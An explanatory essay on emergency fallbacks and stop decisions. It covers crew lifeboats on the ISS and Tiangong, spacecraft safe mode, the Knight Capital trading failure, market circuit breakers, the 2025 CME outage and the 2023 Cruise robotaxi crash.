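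Roscosmos decided to launch the next Soyuz early and without a crew. On 11 February, days before the planned launch, a Russian cargo ship docked at the station also lost its coolant. Roscosmos postponed the launch while engineers checked whether the replacement shared a manufacturing defect with the two leaking craft. It eventually blamed outside impacts for both leaks. Because the replacement was the next crew's capsule, that crew no longer had one, so Rubio and the cosmonauts stayed until September and spent 371 days in orbit instead of about six months.

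### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner carried its first astronauts, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, to the ISS in June 2024. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), an account of NASA's investigation, says that five thrusters failed on approach and the craft could no longer move forward. Wilmore flew it by hand while the team recovered four of the thrusters with test firings. The investigators supported continuing to dock, because backing away or returning to Earth immediately could have made the thruster problems worse.

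For most of that summer, officials said that the crew could use Starliner to escape in an emergency, but would not commit to a normal return in it. These positions are compatible because a lifeboat only has to be safer than staying. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a damaged capsule kills its crew on one return in 50 and a sound one on one in 500. If a fire on the station would kill half of those who stayed, leaving in the damaged capsule is 25 times safer than staying. With no fire, it is much safer to wait for the sound capsule. A 1 percent chance of having to flee in the damaged one during the wait adds only 0.01 × 1/50, or one in 5,000, to the risk.

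NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, an independent group that reports to the agency and Congress, wrote in its annual report that engineers could not quantify the risk of further thruster failures on Boeing's Starliner (NASA, 2025). On 24 August 2024, NASA officials voted unanimously to bring the astronauts home in a SpaceX Dragon, while Boeing voted to use Starliner (*SpaceX to return Boeing's Starliner astronauts from space next year*, Lincoln Daily News).

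The replacement could not come straight away because Starliner and a Dragon occupied the only two ports on the American side of the station that fitted these capsules. Starliner left on 6 September, and the next Dragon arrived 23 days later with two empty seats. In an evacuation between those dates, Wilmore and Williams would have had to ride in the cargo area of the Dragon already there. Starliner's spacesuits also do not connect to a Dragon, much as Apollo's square filters did not fit round openings. This time the station's managers had kept Dragon suits on board as a precaution, and the panel praised their foresight.

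Starliner landed safely without a crew, though a thruster on the crew module also failed during the return. According to The Space Review, NASA officials said at the time that the problems on the way down would not have prevented a safe return with astronauts. The later investigation found that the capsule had no fault tolerance left, and that losing one more thruster on the same axis would have killed a crew. Both statements can be true, because that additional failure did not happen.

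The advisory panel had at first praised NASA for demanding proof that the capsule was safe, instead of making doubters prove that it was not. But some of the people involved in the decision, among 66 interviewed for the investigation, remembered that doubters did have to prove it was unsafe, and described shouting in meetings and discouragement of dissent. The interviews are stronger evidence on this point, because the people who had to argue the case were better placed to notice which side had to prove it.

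The panel became more critical. *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously* (Clark, 2025) reported its finding that NASA should have declared a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after docking. Either would have made NASA's safety office responsible for the investigation. Without either declaration, some managers tried to prove Starliner safe, while others thought a Dragon should be the default unless engineers could explain the failures. According to SpaceQ, the panel formally recommended that NASA's rules require such a declaration whenever an event affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft.

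The confusion over authority killed no one because the crew could wait safely on the station. On Apollo 13, weeks of argument about who should make a decision would have been fatal. In February 2026, NASA classified the Starliner flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. In June, Spaceflight Now (2026) reported that the next Starliner flight, which will carry only cargo, still had no firm date.

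### Shenzhou-20

Three Chinese astronauts were about to leave the Tiangong space station in Shenzhou-20 when they noticed a small triangular mark at the edge of a window. According to Shine's *How China responds to cracks in the window of Shenzhou-20*, they photographed it from inside, the station's robotic arm photographed it from outside, and engineers on the ground concluded that cracks went through the glass. The China Manned Space Agency said that debris had probably struck the window and that the capsule no longer met the requirements for a crewed return, according to a statement quoted in Universe Today's *Chinese Astronauts Return After a Delay Imposed by Space Junk*. Chinese state television reported that the fragment was less than a millimetre across.

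A relief crew had arrived days earlier in Shenzhou-21, so there were six people on the station and only three seats in an undamaged capsule. On 14 November the Shenzhou-20 crew went home in Shenzhou-21. That left the relief crew with only the damaged Shenzhou-20, although DW notes that Chinese protocols call for a usable craft at the station at all times.

Sending one crew home was a better decision than it looks. If everyone had waited for the replacement, six people would have shared three sound seats, and three of them would have had to rely on the damaged capsule in an emergency. The return left the same number of people exposed, but it also cut the demand on the station's supplies and freed the docking port that the replacement used.

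China could send a replacement because it keeps a rocket and capsule on standby at the launch site. Physics World reported in November 2025 that the standby craft could launch within eight days. Shenzhou-22 launched uncrewed 20 days after the discovery. ISS Tracker's *China faces temporary emergency launch gap after space station lifeboat crisis* puts the launch campaign at about 16 days, down from the usual 30 or so. The eight days may count from a later stage of preparation, but a crew working out how long it might have to wait needs the 20-day figure.

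Launching the standby craft also left China with no complete replacement to send for at least eight weeks if a second capsule had failed. Evelyn (2026), in *Shenzhou-20 spacecraft returns safely to Earth*, reported that by 19 January the next capsule, Shenzhou-23, had reached the launch site but its rocket was still at the factory.

Shenzhou-22 brought a device that astronauts used to reinforce Shenzhou-20's cracked window from the inside. Shenzhou-20 then landed without a crew on 19 January 2026. The landing does not show that a crew could have survived the trip in November, because the window had since been reinforced. The stranded crew returned in Shenzhou-22 on 29 May, after 210 days in orbit. *China's Shenzhou-21 Crew Returns to Earth* (2026) reports that Shenzhou-23, which carried their replacements, has a better-protected window.

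China has also shortened the trip home. The Shenzhou-20 crew's return in Shenzhou-21 was the first to use a three-orbit route, which took 5.5 hours and which its developers describe as a faster way to evacuate the station, according to Global Times' *Shenzhou-21 crew returns to Earth; taikonaut brings back apple from space* (2026). People's Daily's *China's Dongfeng landing site ready to welcome return of astronauts aboard Shenzhou-23* (2026) reports that ground teams held a full search, rescue and recovery drill on 26 November, four days before the capsule landed safely with its crew of three. Such a drill does not test whether astronauts could board a capsule in time during an emergency on the station.

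### Safe mode

An uncrewed spacecraft's nearest equivalent to a lifeboat is safe mode, in which the software stops planned activities and switches off scientific instruments and other nonessential equipment. Safe mode keeps the radio and heaters running, with enough attitude control to point the antenna at Earth and, on a solar-powered craft, the panels at the Sun.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had overloaded while compressing old data and storing the commands for the flyby at the same time. The craft switched to its backup computer and transmitted a fault report, and controllers were out of contact for 81 minutes. A radio signal took about four and a half hours to reach the probe, so controllers had to wait about nine hours for a reply to each message. Engineers restored normal operation on 7 July,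 in time for the flyby, but the mission lost about 30 minor observations.

A spacecraft in safe mode waits for commands because it usually cannot determine why it failed. If it resumed its programme, it might run into the same fault, use up fuel or overwrite the data engineers need to diagnose the failure. A probe with power and heat can usually wait while people on the ground work out what happened.

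A critical event such as a flyby leaves no time to wait, so New Horizons had a different setting for the days around closest approach that let its software clear a fault as best it could and return to its schedule without asking Earth. If it had waited for instructions after a fault, it could have passed Pluto before they arrived.

Safe mode is not a very independent fallback, because it relies on the damaged vehicle itself. Controllers lost Mars Global Surveyor in November 2006 after a fault made the orbiter turn to an emergency position that left one battery facing the Sun. The battery overheated, and the software treated the heat as a sign of overcharging and cut charging short. Both batteries were probably drained within about 12 hours. An earlier command error had also left the antenna pointing the wrong way, so the orbiter could not report its condition.

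### The costs and limits of a lifeboat

Lifeboats also create hazards. Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found in 2001 that accidents with lifeboats and their launching gear had killed 12 professional seafarers over ten years, about one in six of the deaths on the merchant ships it covered. In October 2021, during an engine test, the thrusters of a docked Soyuz fired for longer than planned and turned the whole ISS by 57 degrees. Rehearsals expose faults like these while there is still time to fix them, but they can also cause accidents.

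Lifeboats are also heavy. A Soyuz weighs about seven tonnes, and a standby capsule on the ground needs a rocket as well. Using the crew's own capsule as the lifeboat avoids much of this burden, because the crew needs it for the ordinary journey anyway, as Apollo needed its lander. But the capsule then spends six months outside the station, exposed to the same debris as the station. Small impacts disabled Shenzhou-20 and, if Roscosmos is right, Soyuz MS-22. In both cases people discovered the damage before the crew needed to flee. A crew that discovered such damage during an evacuation would have no good option.

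People may also board a lifeboat too late, as the half-empty first boats of the *Titanic* suggest. NASA used one early on 5 June 2026, when it told five people on the ISS to wait in the docked Dragon during a planned repair. Russian cosmonauts were about to work on a tunnel that has leaked air through cracks since 2019. According to ETV Bharat's *Air Leak Concerns On Space Station Briefly Prompt Astronauts To Take Shelter* (2026), the leak had grown to two pounds of air a day. That was slow, since the station holds more than a tonne of air, but the repair involved cutting a bracket, which could have weakened the structure around it. Roscosmos postponed the cutting, and the five returned to normal duties the same day.

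One of the five, Chris Williams, had come up in Soyuz. Live Science's *NASA astronauts briefly shelter in 'safe haven' procedure following worsening leaks* reports that he would have had to evacuate with the Russian crew. The Soyuz is on the Russian side, where the leak was, and NASA sometimes closes the hatch between the two sides when the tunnel is open. A closed hatch would have separated the safest place to shelter from his seat home. Rubio had faced a similar problem in 2023, and the crew solved it by moving his seat liner into the Dragon.

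Roscosmos decides on repairs to the leaking tunnel, while NASA decides when its astronauts should take refuge. The advisory panel reported that the two agencies do not agree on the cause of the cracks. In October 2026, The Insider's *«Роскосмос» законсервирует переходную камеру на модуле «Звезда»* (2026) cited an analyst who said that Roscosmos had given in to NASA and would close the tunnel for good. The head of Roscosmos, Dmitry Bakanov, denied this on 29 October, according to Kommersant's *Глава «Роскосмоса» опроверг сообщения о консервации модуля «Звезда» на МКС* (2026). His deputy, Sergei Krikalev, had said that the tunnel still worked and that crews were keeping it at between a quarter and a third of normal air pressure.

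## Knight Capital's 45 minutes and the rules for stopping automated trading

A share-trading program is easier to make safe than a spacecraft because switching it off endangers nobody. But on 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States, took about 45 minutes to stop a faulty trading program. By then the program had traded more than 397 million shares by mistake, and the firm ultimately lost over $460 million.

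The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates share trading, investigated Knight. Its 2013 settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, is the main public account of that morning. Knight agreed to the order without admitting or denying the findings.

### One server out of eight

Knight sent many of its orders to the market through a program named SMARS, which split each *parent order* into smaller *child orders*. Its servers still held an old function named Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg used a counter to stop trading once it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which would no longer stop when the parent order was filled.

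In July 2012 Knight was preparing for the launch of a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. Knight installed the code in stages from 27 July, and a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the work, because no procedure required it. An order with the flag would now start the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

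The first sign of trouble came at about 8:01 on 1 August, 89 minutes before the market opened, when Knight's systems began emailing a group of staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". The systems sent 97 of these emails by the opening. The emails named the faulty function, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

At 9:30 flagged orders began to reach the eighth server, which sent out child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's systems recorded that the parent orders were complete, but this information did not reach SMARS. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account, which held trades that the systems could not match to an order. They could not quickly tell where the positions came from, because the account held several kinds of positions. The monitoring tool did not display the limits, raised no alarms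 and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while SMARS kept trading. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a standard and usually sound response when trouble follows an update, but this previous version contained Power Peg. Flagged orders were still arriving, so the seven servers began to fail in the same way as the eighth.

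The faulty code turned 212 parent orders into about 4 million trades. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others, which it would have to buy back. Its own share price fell by three-quarters in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013). A rival, Getco, helped to rescue the firm and merged with it the following year.

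### What would have stopped it

Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, but nothing happened when the account passed it. The unwanted positions came to $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, or about $148 million a minute. A rough calculation shows what earlier stops would have saved, if the positions grew steadily and the loss was always the same 7 percent of their value:

| How trading stops | Time to stop | Unwanted positions | Approximate loss |
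|---|---|---|---|
| Automatically, at the account's $2 million limit | Under 1 second | $2 million | $0.1 million |
| Automatically, at a made-up limit of $100 million for the whole firm | 41 seconds | $100 million | $7 million |
| Someone disconnects SMARS | 5 minutes | $740 million | $51 million |
| Someone disconnects SMARS | 15 minutes | $2.2 billion | $153 million |
| As it happened | 45 minutes | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

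The losses actually grew unevenly because the failed repair made more servers malfunction. Small positions are also easier to sell without moving the price, so an early stop might have cost even less than the table shows. Even if a person had quickly decided to stop trading, Knight would still have lost tens of millions of dollars, so the first stop had to be automatic.

One of Knight's trading groups already had strategies that shut down automatically when they passed a profit-and-loss limit. Knight's order router, SMARS, had no equivalent, although it handled at least 1 percent of all trading in listed American shares.

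If a firm sets its automatic limits too low, it will cut off customers on busy days when nothing is wrong. After a few false stops, somebody will raise the limits or switch them off, as F-16 pilots might with an oversensitive Auto GCAS. A stop also leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, so a sensible limit blocks orders that would add to a position but still lets staff sell.

The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident, and wrote that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. The SEC did not say who should have had the authority to do so, but the guidance would have been of little use without naming someone. Disconnecting SMARS would have stopped business for customers, and a technician who is unsure whether that decision is theirs will tend to keep looking for the bug. American nuclear plants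 deal with this by specifying the lowest rank that may approve a departure from the licence.

An instruction to disconnect first and diagnose afterwards would have been useful. It would have needed a trigger that works without a diagnosis, like those in the symptom-based procedures of nuclear plants. The SEC pointed to one that Knight lacked, a comparison of the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. If far more shares are going out than came in, the program has to stop, whatever the reason.

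Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using data from a weekend disaster recovery test to quote prices the following Monday. The mistake cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its recovery checklist and changed the system involved, but did not ask whether other systems could also send out wrong orders.

### Limits before the trade

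Rule 15c3-5, the SEC's *market access rule*, already required much of what was missing. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to exchanges under the broker's name with no checks in between. Brokers had to comply with most of it from July 2011. A broker with direct access to a market must have controls that:

- block orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set beforehand
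- block orders whose price or size looks wrong, and orders that look like duplicates
- stay under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so that a customer cannot loosen them.

The broker must review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

The limits have to work before an order reaches the market. Knight's monitoring tool worked only after that point, and only if someone who knew the limits by heart was watching it. The firm had nevertheless concluded that it complied with the rule. Its compliance staff had listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but had not considered what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, a weaker claim than the rule requires. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error he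 had not noticed.

Knight paid $12 million in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The fine was small compared with the loss, but the order also showed other firms what the regulator expected. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million*, the law firm WilmerHale advised other brokers to consider carefully whether their own controls were robust. It listed among the SEC's expectations a way to halt a system that behaves abnormally.

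The rule lets each broker choose the size of its limits. That is reasonable, since a limit that suits a small broker would block a large one's normal trading, but a limit gives little protection if it is so high that trading never comes near it.

### Halts for one share and for the whole market

Exchanges also have their own stops, which respond to prices instead of to one firm's behaviour. Regulators introduced market-wide halts, called *circuit breakers*, after 19 October 1987, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies fell by a fifth in a day. Under the rules in force since 2013, all American share trading stops for 15 minutes if the index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if it falls 13 percent. Neither halt applies after 15:25, shortly before the market closes. A fall of 20 percent at any time ends trading for the day.

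Individual shares have had separate protection since the *flash crash* of 6 May 2010, when prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. A very short stop seems to have worked that day. Software at the Chicago exchange operator CME Group detected a cascade of orders and paused trading in S&P 500 contracts for five seconds. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then began to rise.

Today, shares of a large company may normally trade only within 5 percent of their average price over the previous five minutes, and those of most smaller companies within 10 percent. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in those shares pauses for five minutes.

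Neither a market-wide halt nor a single-stock pause would have saved Knight. The market barely moved that morning. The single-stock pauses then in force were triggered by a 10 percent move within five minutes, but they did not apply in the first 15 minutes of trading, when Knight's program was already running. The SEC found that the price moved by more than 10 percent and Knight accounted for over half the trading in only 37 of the 154 stocks. A firm can lose a large sum across many stocks without moving any of them far enough to trigger a halt.

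The market-wide halt went unused from 2013 until the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, and then took effect four times in ten days:

| Date in March 2020 | Time of the 7 percent halt | S&P 500 at the close, against the day before |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 | −5.2% |

The halts did not stop prices from falling on three of the four days. They are meant to give people time to find out what is happening and to bring in buyers, not to prevent declines. Economists have long disagreed about whether they do this or make things worse.

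### Does an approaching halt speed up selling?

Suppose an investor plans to sell shares gradually over an afternoon, and the index is down 6.5 percent. If the drop reaches 7 percent, trading will halt for 15 minutes, and she will be unable to sell even if the news gets worse. She therefore sells everything now. Others do the same, and their selling triggers the halt they wanted to avoid. Economists call this the *magnet effect*.

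Avanidhar Subrahmanyam formalized the argument in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reached a similar conclusion through a different mechanism in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). In their model, optimistic investors borrow to buy shares from pessimistic ones. Investors can't trade during a halt, so the optimists have to repay their loans before it begins, and the price drops to what the pessimists will pay. Investors anticipate this, which makes prices lower and more volatile even when a halt is not imminent.

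The opposing argument is that a fast crash scares off buyers who would otherwise step in, because they do not know what price their orders will get. Greenwald and Stein argued in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991) that a halt reduces this uncertainty by giving buyers time to see the orders building up before they decide.

China's market-wide trading halts are a striking example of the magnet effect. In January 2016 China introduced a rule that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall and closed the market for the day after a 7 percent fall. On 7 January the market reached the first threshold within 15 minutes of opening, and the second about two minutes after trading resumed. Regulators suspended the rule that evening, after four trading days. The thresholds were only two points apart, compared with six or seven in the United States,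 so anyone who missed the first chance to sell had a strong reason to sell quickly when trading resumed.

A single case cannot show whether the prospect of a halt speeds up a fall, because markets near a threshold are usually falling for some other reason and the fall might have sped up anyway. *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Cho, Russell and colleagues, 2003) dealt with part of this problem by modelling the ordinary behaviour of prices on the Taiwan exchange, where no share could move beyond a daily limit, and looking for extra acceleration near the limit. It found clear acceleration towards the upper limit but only weak evidence of it towards the lower limit, which is the one that matters in a crash.

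*How Effective Are Trading Pauses?* (Hautsch and Horvath, 2019) is probably the best-designed study. It examined the pauses for single shares that followed the flash crash, using a difference-in-differences design that subtracted the change in trading in a comparison group without a pause from the change around a pause. This removes much of the effect of the price swing itself. The study found that traders behaved differently when they expected a pause, and that pauses tended to interrupt price trends and help the market find a new price. But the pauses did not calm the market, since volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices increased afterwards.

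That result may not carry over to market-wide halts. An investor who cannot sell one company's shares for five minutes can sell something similar, but in a market-wide halt there is little else to sell. A group of exchanges and trading firms reviewed the four halts of March 2020 and concluded the following year that the halts appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. However, the group included the organisations that run the halt mechanism, and there is no good comparison for four halts in ten days of a pandemic. The evidence suggests that traders anticipate halts and that thresholds set close together are dangerous, but the effect of the present American thresholds on selling is still uncertain.

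### When the exchange itself fails

A 15-minute halt depends on the exchange being able to reopen afterward. On the night of 27 November 2025, Thanksgiving in the United States, CME Group had to stop trading because its computers were overheating. CME runs the main markets for *futures*, contracts to buy or sell something later at an agreed price, in assets from oil and gold to US government bonds.

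CME's computers are in Aurora, near Chicago, in a data centre that CME sold to CyrusOne in 2016 and now rents. The day before the outage, staff and contractors had switched the cooling towers to cold-weather mode. In Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025), CyrusOne said they had not followed the standard procedure for draining the towers, which overloaded the cooling system. According to a Bloomberg article republished by Carrier Management (2025), the site was about 20 years old and did not automate critical functions.

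The times, in Chicago, were as follows:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 November, 4:19 | CyrusOne first tells clients, including CME, of a problem |
| 20:41 | CME emails its clients that markets have halted |
| 28 November, 7:30 | Futures and options trading reopens |

The first entry comes from a confidential analysis described in Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Woes Started 12 Hours Before Markets Opened* (2025). CME therefore had more than 16 hours' notice of a problem, though the first message about cooling may not have looked like a threat to trading. The reopening time is from The TRADE's *CME Group markets remain halted* (2025). Counting from CME's email, that makes the stoppage 10 hours and 49 minutes long, which fits Bloomberg's figure of more than 10 hours. Reuters' *Global futures reopen after exchange operator CME hit by hours-long outage* (2025) reported more than 11 hours.

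As at Knight, the first repairs made things worse. CME said CyrusOne's initial attempts had "further exacerbated the problem" and eventually led several chillers to fail. Temperatures inside rose above 38 °C although it was freezing outside, according to *Worldwide markets roiled by data-center snafu in Chicago suburb* (Doherty, Almeida and colleagues, 2025).

CME had a fallback for a failure at the Aurora data centre. CME Group's *Disaster Recovery Scenarios* explains that a second data centre in the New York area can run its markets, and that CME redirects the network so customers need not change their settings. CME, not CyrusOne, was responsible for deciding whether to switch. CME's website says that CME Group escalates incidents from local response teams to a Crisis Management Team according to severity, but not who may order the switch.

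CME decided not to use the backup. Doherty and colleagues, citing an unnamed person with direct knowledge, attributed this to information that the outage would be brief. Bloomberg's account in Carrier Management adds that the recovery plan was complex and that CME could not keep trading running seamlessly. According to a CME Group notice (2025), switching to the backup at that time automatically cancelled customers' standing orders, which are meant to stay open until a set date or until the customer withdraws them. CME was about to change this, and has not given the cancellations as a reason for its decision.

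Waiting was a defensible choice at first. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that nine cooling faults out of ten take half an hour to fix and the tenth takes ten hours, and that switching costs as much as losing two hours of trading. At the start, the expected outage is

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 hours

so it is better to wait. If half an hour passes without a repair, the fault must be the long kind. The exchange now faces nine and a half more hours, and switching saves seven and a half of them.

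Real operators do not know the odds, but they can still limit the time lost by waiting for as long as the switch would take, then switching. If the switch takes two hours, they never lose more than four, which is twice what someone with perfect foresight could achieve. Without a deadline, operators can treat each new estimate of a brief delay as another reason to wait. Doherty and colleagues report that CME sent clients a series of emails that night assuring them of a fix in the "near term".

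An exchange has good reasons to be wary of its backup. On 24 January 2023, more than 250 stocks on the New York Stock Exchange began trading without their usual opening auction, and the exchange had to cancel thousands of trades. It blamed a manual error involving its disaster recovery system. Switching to the backup on a holiday night would also have affected many firms when they had few staff at work. But the stoppage lasted through the Asian trading day and much of the European one, on the last trading day of the month, when many investors needed to adjust their positions.

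The backup also has to work for the firms that connect to the exchange. CME's plan for a failure of its production room assumes that the space for traders' own servers, in the same Aurora building, stays available. But a cooling failure can overheat both, which makes it a common-cause failure. *Chicago data centre outage forced clearers to turn away clients* (Clancy, 2025) reported that some firms that handle trades for others had to refuse business.

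CME also runs a *clearing house*, which stands between buyers and sellers and guarantees their trades if one side defaults. American rules require clearing houses as important as CME's to plan to recover within two hours of a disruption. WatersTechnology's *CME’s Duffy addresses outages as exchanges push toward 24/7 trading* (2026) reports that CME's clearing house was down for eight hours and 31 minutes in the last quarter of 2025, the most in any quarter since early 2017. It lists two more major outages at CME, on 27 January and 25 February 2026.

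CyrusOne said that it had changed its cold-weather procedures, put more engineers on site and increased training. CME continues to rehearse the switch with its customers. The script for a 2026 exercise (CME Group, 2026) simulates an outage at Aurora and moves the markets to the New York site. The exercise tests the equipment and connections but not the decision to switch, which has already been made when it begins. In October, CME Group (2026) announced that a disaster recovery site in Dallas, part of its move to Google's cloud, had been open for testing since June. Its new main site, due to open for client testing in mid-2027, will also be in Aurora.

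## The Cruise robotaxi that stopped and then moved, 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless Cruise taxi hit a pedestrian and stopped automatically. An instant later, another automatic response set it moving again, and it dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

The taxi belonged to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors (GM) that had charged for driverless rides in the city since June 2022. Most of what outsiders know comes from two investigations that Cruise commissioned. The engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel examined how the company dealt with officials afterwards. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with a California regulator but blacked out large parts of Exponent's analysis. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the safety engineer Philip Koopman (2024) merged the reports' timelines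 and drew safety lessons that both firms had treated as outside their task.

### The crash

The robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. Times below are measured from the moment the robotaxi hit her.

| Seconds | Event | Robotaxi's speed (mph) |
|---|---|---|
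| −7.9 | She steps into the crosswalk | About 5.5 |
| −5.3 | She leaves the robotaxi's lane and enters the Nissan's | About 13.5 |
| −4.7 | Oncoming traffic blocks her way and she stops in front of the Nissan | – |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 |
| −0.78 | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 |
| −0.25 | The robotaxi's software orders braking and a slight turn to the right | 19.1 |
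| 0 | The robotaxi hits her | 18.6 |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | It stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, with her underneath | Up to 7.7 |
| 5.8 | The software detects that the wheels are turning unevenly and orders a stop | – |
| 8.8 | It stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 |

The Nissan's driver fled. Exponent found no broken sensor or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. The robotaxi had tracked both the woman and the Nissan, and their predicted paths were consistent with a collision. But the software checked only whether either would cross the robotaxi's path, not whether they might hit each other.

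Exponent calculated that the robotaxi would have narrowly avoided her if it had ordered full braking at the moment she landed. It gave the order 0.53 seconds later, after covering about 15 of the 21.5 feet to her. Exponent thought a human driver probably could not have avoided her either, since people take 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond even to a hazard they expect. It also said the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, because the Nissan hit her more than two seconds before the last moment when braking could have prevented the collision.

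### Why the car pulled over

After a collision, Cruise's software estimated its severity and chose a response accordingly. The estimate depended partly on what the car had hit and which side of the car was struck. As a precaution, the software treated any small or unidentified object as a person, and that rule worked here. If it had also recognised a frontal impact, it would have ordered an emergency stop. But it recorded a side impact, which it rated as less severe, so it chose to pull over in the outermost lane, away from moving traffic.

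Pulling over is a sensible response to a scrape with another car. In this case the software lacked three pieces of information that would have ruled it out:

- It did not know where the woman was. The car's own body hid most of her from its lidar sensors, which measure distance with laser pulses. They could pick up only one raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car.
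- It did not know that anyone was underneath. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, and the software briefly detected the legs, but it never identified them as part of a person.
- It did not know that it had already arrived. The car was in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software went looking for another place to stop.

A person could have supplied the missing information. Cruise's remote assistants in Arizona were connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. By then the car was already dragging her, because the software had waited only a twentieth of a second before moving off. Exponent wrote that an alert driver would have known the car had hit something and would not have driven on without investigating.

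The dragging ended because one of the rear wheels was turning at a different rate from the others. The software interpreted this as a failed wheel-speed sensor, according to software engineer Dan Luu's notes on the Quinn Emanuel report. Otherwise the car could have continued for up to 100 feet. Stopping was the right response despite the wrong diagnosis, as can happen with symptom-based procedures in nuclear plants, which also do not depend on finding the cause. The car took three seconds to stop from less than 8 mph, but would have needed less than one at the average braking rate of its first stop.

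### A stopped car in a live lane

Cruise's software was pulling over to reach a minimal risk condition. California's rules defined this as a low-risk condition that a vehicle falls back to when its driving system fails or when a human driver does not take over as requested. The definition covers a car that can no longer drive itself, but Cruise applied the idea to a car that had just hit someone.

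Koopman argues that the term implies too much. The engineering standard behind it requires only a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, and another choice may be safer. A fixed strategy for reaching such a condition can therefore fail in a complicated scene. He recommends that after a collision a vehicle should not move until it has located every vulnerable person, including anyone who might be under it. He thinks a short wait for remote assistance is justified even if it holds up traffic.

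Staying stopped in a live lane is also dangerous, because another driver may hit the car or it may block an ambulance. Before the crash, San Francisco officials had repeatedly complained that robotaxis stalled in traffic and got in the way of emergency crews. Koopman suspects, without direct evidence, that this criticism encouraged a design that moved off the road quickly. He agrees that clearing the lane quickly is generally desirable.

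Whether to move depends on how likely it is that someone is underneath. Suppose that moving with a person there does 1,000 times as much harm as staying put, and that moving with nobody there does none. If *p* is the chance of a person underneath, moving is better only when

*p* × 1,000 < 1, so *p* < 0.1 percent

In other words, if the car pulled over after 1,000 collisions like this one, the designers could accept a person being underneath in at most one of them. The car had just hit something that its software was required to treat as a person, so the software had no basis for assuming the risk was that low.

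The threshold is higher on a fast motorway, where staying put is much more dangerous. If moving with someone underneath were only 20 times as harmful as staying there, the threshold would be 5 percent. The street in San Francisco had a speed limit of 25 mph.

The car could also have waited briefly. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that a person is under the car, and that blocking the lane for the ten minutes until company staff arrive does 1 unit of harm. Suppose also that a remote assistant answers after ten seconds and spots a trapped person 99 times out of 100.

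| Response | Expected harm |
|---|---|
| Pull over at once | 10 |
| Stay put for ten minutes | 1 |
| Wait ten seconds for the assistant, then decide | About 0.13 |

Most of the 0.13 comes from the rare cases when the assistant misses someone. The advantage of waiting disappears if nobody answers, so the software also needs a rule for that case. With these numbers, the car should stay where it is.

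### Planning for more than one possibility

The robotaxi relied on *reactive switching*. It followed one plan until a collision, then switched to the response that matched its best estimate of what had happened. Run-time assurance also works by switching, but its monitor must act before the system leaves the safe states.

*Contingency planning* keeps several explanations open at once. The planner lists the situations the car might be in and estimates how likely each one is. It then looks for a single first move that leaves a safe way to continue in all of them. The car commits only to that move, and chooses a branch once its sensors or a remote assistant have established which situation is real. If *s* stands for a situation on the list, the planner has to

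minimise: cost of the first move + sum over *s* of (probability of *s* × cost of the branch for *s*)

subject to: the first move and the branch for *s* are together safe in *s*, for every *s*

Probabilities affect the cost but not the safety condition. A first move that is dangerous in any listed situation is out, however well it suits the most likely one. For the robotaxi after its first stop, the choice would have looked like this:

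| First move | If nobody is underneath | If somebody is underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Pull over at once | Safe | Drags the person |
| Stay still with the hazard lights on | Safe; the car can pull over later | Safe; the car stays until rescuers arrive |

Staying still is the only action that is safe in both cases, so a contingency planner can start with it before determining which case is true.

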